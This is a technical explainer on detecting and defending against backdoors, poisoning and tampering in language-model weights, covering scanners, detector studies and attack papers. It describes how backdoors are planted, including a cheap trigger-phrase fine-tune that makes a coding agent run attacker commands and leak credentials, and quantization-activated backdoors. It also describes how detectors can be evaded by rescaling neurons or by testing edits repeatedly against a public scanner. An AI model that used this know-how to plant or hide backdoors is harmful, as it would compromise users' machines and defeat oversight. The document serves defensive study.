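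Many validators save time by finding the largest magnitude in a tensor and testing only that. A typical loop starts at zero and updates the maximum whenever it finds a larger number, so it skips NaNs, which never compare as larger. Python's built-in `max` function returns 1 for the list [1, NaN] but NaN for [NaN, 1], so the result can depend on where in the tensor the NaN is. The NumPy library's maximum returns NaN in both cases, but a validator that rejects only maximums above a limit such as 100 will still accept the tensor, because NaN > 100 is false.

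The Q4_0 quantizer in ggml uses a loop of this kind to find the largest weight in each block. If one of the 32 weights is a NaN, the loop skips it and the block gets an ordinary scale based on the other 31. The program then converts the NaN to an integer. C doesn't define the result, but whatever integer ends up in the file will be valid. A check of the quantized file would therefore miss the meaningless weight, so the original weights need checking before quantization.

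A NaN in a layer's weights makes the layer's mean and standard deviation NaN, which can disable a statistical test that uses them. A scanner should therefore search for non-finite values first.

Compiling the validator with `-ffinite-math-only` can remove correct tests for NaN and infinity, because the option lets the compiler assume that these values never occur. llama.cpp's *ggml : prevent builds with -ffinite-math-only* explains that the developers banned the option after it led to inconsistent results, apparently because the SiLU function returned NaN or garbage where it should have returned zero. The compiler could remove the FP32 checks, which call the standard functions `isinf` and `isnan`, but the option would not affect the BF16 and FP16 checks, which use integer tests.

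Another change to llama.cpp, *check for nans in imatrix and quantize*, adds a sounder check. An importance matrix records how strongly the inputs to each weight respond to sample text, and it guides quantization. The program stops if any value in this matrix is not finite, so it catches both NaN and infinity.

### Comparing neurons with their peers

A backdoor usually consists of ordinary finite numbers. To find one without the original, a scanner can look for neurons that differ from the rest of their layer. It calculates the norm *r* of each neuron's weights, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the norms in the layer. The neuron's z-score is

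*z* = (*r* − μ)/σ.

If the neuron norms average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a neuron with a norm of 1.40 has a z-score of 8 and stands out. Checking norms misses an edited neuron whose norm is close to 1.00, whatever that neuron computes. It can also miss a rank-one edit like PoisonGPT's, because such an edit can spread its changes over all the neurons in a matrix.

A z-score limit of 3 can cause false alarms in large layers and miss outliers in small ones. If the norms follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of neurons have a z-score above 3 by chance, which is around 17 in a clean layer of 12,288. In a layer of ten neurons, no z-score can exceed 3, because an outlier raises the mean and standard deviation used to calculate its own z-score. If nine norms are equal and the tenth is larger, the tenth gets a z-score of exactly 3 whether it is twice as large or a thousand times as large.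 Using the median and the typical distance from the median avoids this problem because one outlier barely changes either.

Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* describes ModelAudit, a security scanner that includes tests of this kind. It looks for output neurons with unusually large weights, using a default z-score limit of 3, and for individual weights more than three standard deviations from what is normal for the layer. It also compares the directions of the neurons' weight vectors, with a default minimum cosine similarity of 0.7. It concentrates on the final layer, on the theory that backdoors in classifiers are usually located there.

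These settings suit small classifiers better than language models. Two neurons in a hidden layer of a language model typically have a cosine similarity close to zero, so a minimum of 0.7 would flag nearly every neuron. ModelAudit treats a model with more than 10,000 outputs as a language model and skips the statistical tests for it by default. Its weight scanner does not accept GGUF files. The scanner's documentation lists its thresholds but no detection or false-positive rates.

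ModelAudit also checks the structure of Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX files, covering offsets, tensor sizes, suspicious metadata and, in ONNX files, references to data elsewhere on the computer. A separate scanner searches chat templates for code that could take over the machine. Like Hugging Face's scans, it would probably miss a template that only adds a hidden instruction.

A scanner can similarly compare a LoRA adapter's rank, its scaling factor and the singular values of its update with those of other adapters. An adapter contains two thin matrices, A and B, and a scaling factor *s*, and loading it adds the update *s*BA to a weight matrix. Suppose the update has singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 84, and the largest value contributes 81 of that, or 96%, so nearly the whole update acts in one direction. This could be a sign of a backdoor, but a harmless adapter trained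 for one narrow behavior might look the same.

### The LayerFault test files

LayerFault publishes 399 deliberately faulty model repositories on Hugging Face for testing scanners. They cover unsafe pickle files, damaged Safetensors headers, altered tokenizers and templates, false claims about a model's origin, and synthetic weight anomalies. The models with weight anomalies have only 128 parameters each, and their names include *weights-single-embedding-outlier*, *weights-sparse-delta-concentration* and *weights-distributed-small-delta*. The last two names refer to a delta, so a scanner would presumably need the original to find the fault.

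Each page lists which rules in LayerFault's scanner should trigger, which might (candidate rules), and which should not. The *weights-clean-base-control* model should trigger none and pass. Its page says the labels describe what each file contains and "do not claim that a matching Layerfault detector already exists". Some files may be designed to expose a fault that the scanner misses.

LayerFault's *lora-anomaly-suite* combines several anomalies in one small adapter, including an odd rank, odd scaling and weights concentrated in a few places. Its page lists two rules as expected to trigger and six as candidates. LayerFault's *lora-rank-anomaly* contains only the rank anomaly, yet its page lists the rank rule only as a candidate and no rule as expected. Counting every file in the collection as a detection would therefore overestimate what the scanner detects.

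The files are useful for confirming that a rule works on the case it was written for and that a later version of the scanner hasn't broken it. They can't show how often a statistical rule would raise false alarms on real models, because 128 synthetic numbers don't reproduce the natural variation in a trained layer with thousands of neurons.

### Detecting Lazarus edits

Zeng and colleagues tested detection on real language models, 114 edited and 103 clean, without giving the detectors an original for comparison. The edited models came from three originals, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, with two kinds of trigger for each. For each of the six combinations of model and trigger, the researchers made one edit by direct calculation and 18 by further training with different settings. The clean models were the three originals and 100 other public models.

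Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first audited every file. Each audit ran in a fresh session with a two-hour limit. The auditor could run the model as well as inspect its weights, so the test was not purely static. The auditor had no information about the attack, the trigger or the payload, and it could judge the model tampered with, clean or undetermined.

| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
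|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits and never declared any model clean. Opus recognized most of the clean models but also cleared 47 edited ones (41%), so its "clean" verdicts were weak evidence of safety.

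In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron model and recovered the payload's text. This result is less impressive than it looks because the instructions gave a neuron number as an example, and it happened to be one of the seven. A second auditor with the same instructions wrongly reported tampering in the clean Nemotron.

The researchers then built a detector that needs less compute and uses only the weights. It calculates five features from the last gated layer, where Lazarus makes its edits. The first two combine the norms of each neuron's gate, up and down vectors. An AI model that had information about the attack's code suggested this kind of feature.

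The *three-projection sum* adds the logarithms of the three norms. The detector standardizes this sum against the layer's median and keeps the most extreme value, high or low.

*Rank agreement* sorts the neurons by each norm separately. In a layer of *N* neurons, one with rank *r* gets log *N* − log min(*r*, *N* + 1 − *r*) points, so neurons near either end of a list score highly. The detector adds each neuron's points across the three lists and keeps the highest total. With 12,288 neurons and natural logarithms, a neuron that comes first in all three lists scores 28.2, while one in the middle of all three scores 2.1.

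The other three features describe the neuron with the largest down vector and follow from how the attack works. One is the cosine similarity between the neuron's gate and up vectors, because the directly calculated edit makes them equal. Another is how closely its down vector points toward a single vocabulary token, because each edited neuron has to promote one payload token. The last is the size of its down vector compared with the others in the layer.

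There is a mathematical reason to expect large norms. Since silu(*z*) is never larger in magnitude than *z*, a neuron's activation on an input *h* is at most ‖*g*‖‖*u*‖‖*h*‖². Its contribution to the layer's output is therefore at most ‖*g*‖‖*u*‖‖*d*‖‖*h*‖². If the attack needs a contribution of at least γ from that neuron, then

‖*g*‖‖*u*‖‖*d*‖ ≥ γ/‖*h*‖².

Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this bound for edits that use one neuron per payload token. The bound guarantees detection only if every clean neuron's product is below a threshold and every edited neuron's product is above it. If the attacker divides the work among more neurons, the guaranteed minimum for the largest product falls in proportion. The proof applies to a simple threshold on the product, not to the detector the team tested.

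That detector combines the five features with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature and produces a probability. The team trained it on 151 of the 217 models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean. The alarm threshold was a probability of 0.5.

| Features used | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 77.1% | 12.9% |
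| Token alignment | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Size of the down vector | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| These three together | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Three-projection sum | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| These two together | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 77% to 98% for detection and from 2% to 26% for false positives.

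The detection rate may also be lower on new models. The random split put edited versions of the same three originals in both the training and test sets, often with the same neurons edited and only the training settings changed. A harder test would train the detector on edits to two of the models and test it on edits to the third.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge testing the detector only on Lazarus edits, and they report no adaptive test, in which an attacker knows the features and tries to avoid them. An attacker could, for example, repeatedly double an edited neuron's up vector and halve its down vector, which leaves the neuron's output unchanged, until another neuron had the largest down vector. Three of the five features would then describe the wrong neuron. The three-projection sum would stay the same, but on its own it flagged 45% of the clean models.

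### False alarms among many models

A false-positive rate of 9.7% might be tolerable for a company that checks three models a year, but not for a hub that checks every upload. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models and one in 1,000 contains a Lazarus edit. (This proportion is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real one.)

| | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 100 | 91 | 9 |
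| Clean | 99,900 | 9,670 | 90,230 |

The detector raises 9,761 alarms, of which 91 are correct, or about one in 107. A flagged model is roughly nine times as likely to have been edited as an unchecked one, but it is still almost certainly unedited. Among the models that pass, about one in 10,000 has been edited.

GPT-6 Astra's audits caught 73% of the edits and flagged one of 103 clean models. By the same calculation, about 7% of their alarms would be correct, but this figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. Auditing each model for up to two hours would also be expensive for a hub.

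For half the alarms to be correct, the five-feature detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% at its current detection rate. Showing this takes far more than 31 clean models. Even with no false alarms, the team would have to test the detector on roughly 3,300 independent clean models to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.09%. Until then, a hub could use alarms to choose which uploads to compare with their declared originals, but not which to remove.

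## Edits that pass static inspection

A user who has no original to compare with might argue that a model is safe to run if its files pass every static check. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The publisher was honest, so the model was harmless when it was released.
- The file that passed the check is the one that runs.
- Harmful edits leave abnormal statistics in the weights.
- The detector's tests included edits of the kind that matters.

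Each of these is true of some models and false of others.

### A dishonest publisher

If a publisher trains a backdoor into a model and releases it under its own name, the signature is genuine and every download matches the release. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on October 6, 2026, describes how the security company built such a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

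Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse requests by finding the direction in the weights that produces refusals and subtracting it. People who download an abliterated model expect its weights to differ from the original developer's, so a mismatch doesn't alarm them. The same is true of any fine-tuned or merged model.

ProjectDiscovery trained its model on 500 normal requests to a coding agent and 125 altered ones. In the altered examples, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and the answer was a command to download and run a program from an address the company controlled. The model learned only the address, so whoever controls it can replace the program months after release. Training took about two and a half hours on one GPU and cost about $8, and the whole project cost less than $50.

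When ProjectDiscovery ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the trigger made it send the project's credentials to an outside server. In a separate evaluation, the model produced the command for all 50 triggered requests and chose the correct tool for all 50 normal ones. A perfect score on 50 trials is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%. ProjectDiscovery also claims that the poisoning causes no loss of performance that a benchmark would detect, but its evidence is the narrow measure of accuracy on these tool choices.

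A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed even less poisoned data. With 15 of 1,500 examples altered (1%), the backdoor worked 75–98% of the time across three training runs, and altering 5% of the examples raised that to 99–100%.

The 7-billion-parameter model would probably pass static checks. The company trained it with LoRA at rank 16, and a harmless adapter of the same rank could change the weights in much the same way.

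A backdoor can be triggered by the subject of the work instead of a fixed phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor of this kind, in which the model infers the subject from many small cues. The author planted it in five open models, with one small fine-tune for each, and saw the same outcome in every model validated. Searching the model's inputs for a suspicious string would not help against this kind of trigger.

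The best defence against a dishonest publisher is to limit what the model can do. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of control, including input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight. An agent that cannot read credentials cannot leak them, even if the backdoor goes undetected. Network restrictions need more care. ProjectDiscovery's model fetched its program from a GitHub address, which many companies allow, but sent the credentials to a different server, which a strict list of permitted addresses would block. These restrictions help little if the harm is in the model's answer, such as a false statement or a subtle flaw in code it writes.

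### Backdoors that appear after quantization

A user may check a full-precision model and then run a quantized copy of it. An attacker can exploit this because many different full-precision models produce the same quantized file. In a Q4_0 block with a scale of 0.01, for example, every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 is stored as the integer 11. In a model with 8 billion weights, the attacker can adjust each weight within its own range to look for a version that behaves normally but becomes harmful when quantized.

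*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) demonstrated this attack against formats that simply round each weight. That version did not work on the more complex GGUF formats, where a converter may fit the scale to a whole block of weights. Changing one weight can then move the rounding boundaries of the others, so the attacker no longer has a fixed range for each weight.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this by using the quantization error, the difference between each weight and its quantized value, as a guide to how far the weight could move. They tested three language models and nine GGUF formats:

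| Behavior that appears after quantization | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7% |
| Inserting content chosen by the attacker | 85.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1% |

The effect is apparently the percentage-point difference between the quantized and full-precision models. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a complicated format is not enough to prevent the attack.

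*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes the conditions this attack depends on. The victim must test the model at full precision and quantize it afterward, and the harmful behavior must look like a natural limitation of the model. This is plausible because people expect a 4-bit copy to be slightly worse. An outside attacker doesn't know which format the victim will use and has to target the common defaults, while an insider at the supplier may know the exact format.

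Neither the rounding check nor a signed statement from an honest converter exposes the attack, because the conversion is correct.

Testers can respond by repeating the tests on the quantized file that will run. The hidden behavior is then active during testing, but a test detects it only if it measures that behavior. A programming benchmark, for example, usually measures whether code works, not whether it is secure. Frequent refusals of harmless requests would be much easier to notice. If the attacker has also added a trigger phrase, the quantized model can pass the repeated tests too.

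Each further conversion creates the same problem. For example, after a user has checked the weights of a clean model, a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor while translating the model into machine code.

### Harmful weights with ordinary statistics

Some edits leave common statistics unchanged. Swapping two weights in a tensor doesn't change its mean, standard deviation, largest value or histogram. The two sign flips that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking didn't change the norm of any row or column.

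A person also cannot tell what weights do by reading them. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with slight changes to its first layer. The write-up plots the difference in weights between a normal model and one with a backdoor that makes it write a chosen string into code. The plot shows where the weights changed but not why.

*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem*, by the security company Semgrep, says that an analyst can take ordinary software apart to determine what it does, but that people have "almost no ability" to do this with models. That claim is a little too strong, because GPT-6 Astra found most of the Lazarus edits without an original to compare against, although it could also run the models.

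Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for certain models, better tools would not detect some backdoors. They gave separate proofs for a user who can only query a model and for one who can read all its weights.

An attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that users cannot detect through queries. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a digital signature. It returns the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original classifier's answer otherwise. The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly, but nobody else can feasibly produce a valid signature. Even a user who can query both classifiers cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It does not cover static validation, because someone who reads the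 weights might find the part that checks the signature.

**Detection with full access to the weights.** The proof for this case covers much narrower classes of model. The main one is a network with random Fourier features, in which the hidden layer is random and training adjusts only the output layer. Hidden neuron *i* computes

cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)),

where *x* is the input, *gᵢ* is a vector of random numbers from a bell curve and *bᵢ* is a random shift. The classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of these values.

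An attacker can draw the vectors *gᵢ* from a different distribution, so that for some secret vector *s*, each *gᵢ*·*s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum changes sign too, so the classifier switches to the other class. The attacker leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

No efficient test can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard, which is roughly the problem of detecting evenly spaced layers hidden in high-dimensional noise. An efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

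Goldwasser and her coauthors proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently detect a direction of unusually high variance in random data if that direction involves only a few coordinates.

These theorems rule out a scanner that efficiently finds every backdoor in every kind of model. They don't cover language models, in which training adjusts all the layers, and they don't show that any particular backdoor in a language model is undetectable. The bound that Zeng and colleagues proved suggests that Lazarus edits using one neuron per payload token are detectable, because those edits must have large norms.

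One remedy is to prevent the attacker from controlling the random numbers. Goldwasser and her coauthors suggest that the customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, and the trainer could then prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. This prevents the attack without having to detect it, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. Further training is not a reliable substitute, because a backdoor can be built to survive it, as the paper also shows.

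### Attackers who know the detector

A detection rate applies only to the kinds of edit tested. The five-feature detector for Lazarus edits examines only the last gated layer. BadEngram changes the fusion parameters of a memory table, so the detector would examine none of the edited weights. ProjectDiscovery's training may have changed the last gated layer, but there is no reason to expect that it produced the pattern the detector learned.

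Detectors that run the model have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoored language models typically share several properties, including a distinctive pattern of attention around the trigger, and describes a scanner based on them. An attacker who knows about this pattern can try to train a backdoor that doesn't produce it.

In an adaptive test, the attacker can include the detector's score in the training objective and search for weights that keep the backdoor but lower the score. A high detection rate measured without such a test is evidence only about attackers who ignore the detector.

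If the scanner is public, an attacker with no new method can still keep testing edits against it. The five-feature detector has a miss rate of 8.6%. If an attacker made 18 versions of an edit and each independently had that chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.914¹⁸, or about 80%. The versions would resemble one another, so the true chance could be much lower. A hub can make this harder by keeping its scanner private and limiting repeated uploads, though the attacker still learns something from each acceptance or rejection.

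### Erasing data hidden in the weights

Another approach is to treat every model the same way, without first deciding whether it is suspicious. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does this to counter malware hidden in the low-order bits of FP32 weights. The malware does nothing unless a separate program extracts and runs it. An earlier attack hid up to 36.9 MB in AlexNet, an image classifier.

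An FP32 weight has 23 fraction bits, which leaves plenty of room to hide data. Foundjem and colleagues hid two real malware files, of 134 KB and 9 MB, in four language and vision models with at most 125 million parameters. Hiding data in the lowest 16 bits had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and using 19 or more bits reduced it by at most 0.78 percentage points.

GrayShield overwrites the lowest 19 bits of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. It keeps the sign, the exponent and the top four fraction bits, so no ordinary weight changes by more than 6.25%. The new bits follow a Gray code, a sequence in which neighboring numbers differ by one bit, and a secret key determines where the sequence starts.

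This works because the new bits don't depend on the hidden data and so contain no information about it. No decoding method can recover the data from them. The same is true of any replacement that doesn't depend on the hidden data, with or without a Gray code or a key.

The researchers also tested attackers who expected some kind of cleaning and stored the data in a more robust way, for example by repeating each bit or adding an error-correcting code. They measured the share of hidden bits that an attacker could still read correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing. These are the approximate averages over five ways of storing the data:

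| Treatment | Hidden bits read correctly | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.0% | 0.05 seconds |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.04 seconds |
| 8-bit quantization | 50.2% | 0.88 seconds |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 54.5% | 13.2 seconds |
| Adding random noise | 61.8% | 0.62 seconds |
| Flipping random bits | 98.3% | 2.59 seconds |

GrayShield changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points, less than one answer on the 512-example test sets. The fixed pattern was slightly faster and, by the same proof, erases the data just as completely. GrayShield's advantage is that it disturbs the distribution of the weights about 25 times less. Its results also varied less between runs, but that doesn't make it more secure.

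The experiments covered only FP32, while most large language models are published in 16-bit formats. Converting a model from FP32 to BF16 already discards the lowest 16 bits of each weight. A BF16 weight still has seven fraction bits that could hold data, and the experiments did not test how well a model works after GrayShield overwrites some of them.

Data in higher bits or in the metadata would survive the treatment. A backdoor probably would too, because GrayShield is designed to preserve the model's behavior. The treatment changes the file's digest, so the user should check the publisher's signature before applying it and record a new digest afterward.

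### Repairing altered weights

PARDEF, a defense by Duan and colleagues, is meant to keep a model working after someone alters its stored weights. It combines secret channel reordering with an error-correcting code and repeated calculations.

PARDEF quantizes the weights to 8 bits and adds one check bit for every seven bits of data. The error-correcting code requires certain groups of bits to contain an even number of ones. A flipped bit breaks this rule in several groups, and the pattern of failures helps the loader identify which bit to restore. The loader is supposed to stop if it finds damage it cannot repair.

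In a test with 50 flipped bits, the code repaired 64–70% of the damaged blocks and detected irreparable damage in another 29–36%. It wrongly decoded the remaining 0.4–0.6% as valid. A single irreparable block stops the model from loading, so an attacker could still make the model unavailable.

When the model runs, PARDEF adds slight random noise to the weights, repeats the calculation five times and averages the results. If the two most likely answers are close, it runs 25 calculations and takes a vote.

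Duan and colleagues tested PARDEF against attackers who knew how it worked. Some attacks targeted individual parts of the defense, and others targeted several parts together. For ResNet32, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, these are the shares of correctly classified images that each attack caused the network to misclassify:

| Type of attack | No defense | PARDEF, parts targeted separately | PARDEF, parts targeted together |
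|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | 82.3% | 40.1% | 48.1% |
| Coordinated changes to channels | 93.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Small changes to many weights | 20.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% |

Targeting the parts together raised the success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points across all the image classifiers in this test. The weakest result was for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where small changes to many weights succeeded in 24.4% of cases. The simpler version of the attack succeeded in 25.7% of cases with no defense.

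PARDEF reduced normal accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points in the main tests and by 1.4 to 2.5 points in two small vision transformers. The protected files were about 70% smaller than the originals because of quantization, but the check bits made them about 14% larger than ordinary 8-bit copies. The median response time in the main tests rose by up to 7%, and an input that needed the 25 calculations took roughly four times as long as usual.

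The strongest version of PARDEF requires trusted hardware to protect the secret reordering. It also works better against changes made before loading. With 75 flipped bits, attacks on the stored file succeeded 44–49% of the time, compared with 68–75% for attacks on the weights in memory. Duan and colleagues did not test language models, and their attacks were meant to cause errors rather than plant a backdoor.

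The check bits cannot replace a trusted digest, because an attacker who can rewrite the whole file and knows the code could probably recalculate them to match the altered weights. The digest would still expose the change. The code is more useful against accidental damage, which it can often repair. It protects whatever weights the publisher encoded, so it would repair damage to a backdoor as readily as damage to the rest of the model.
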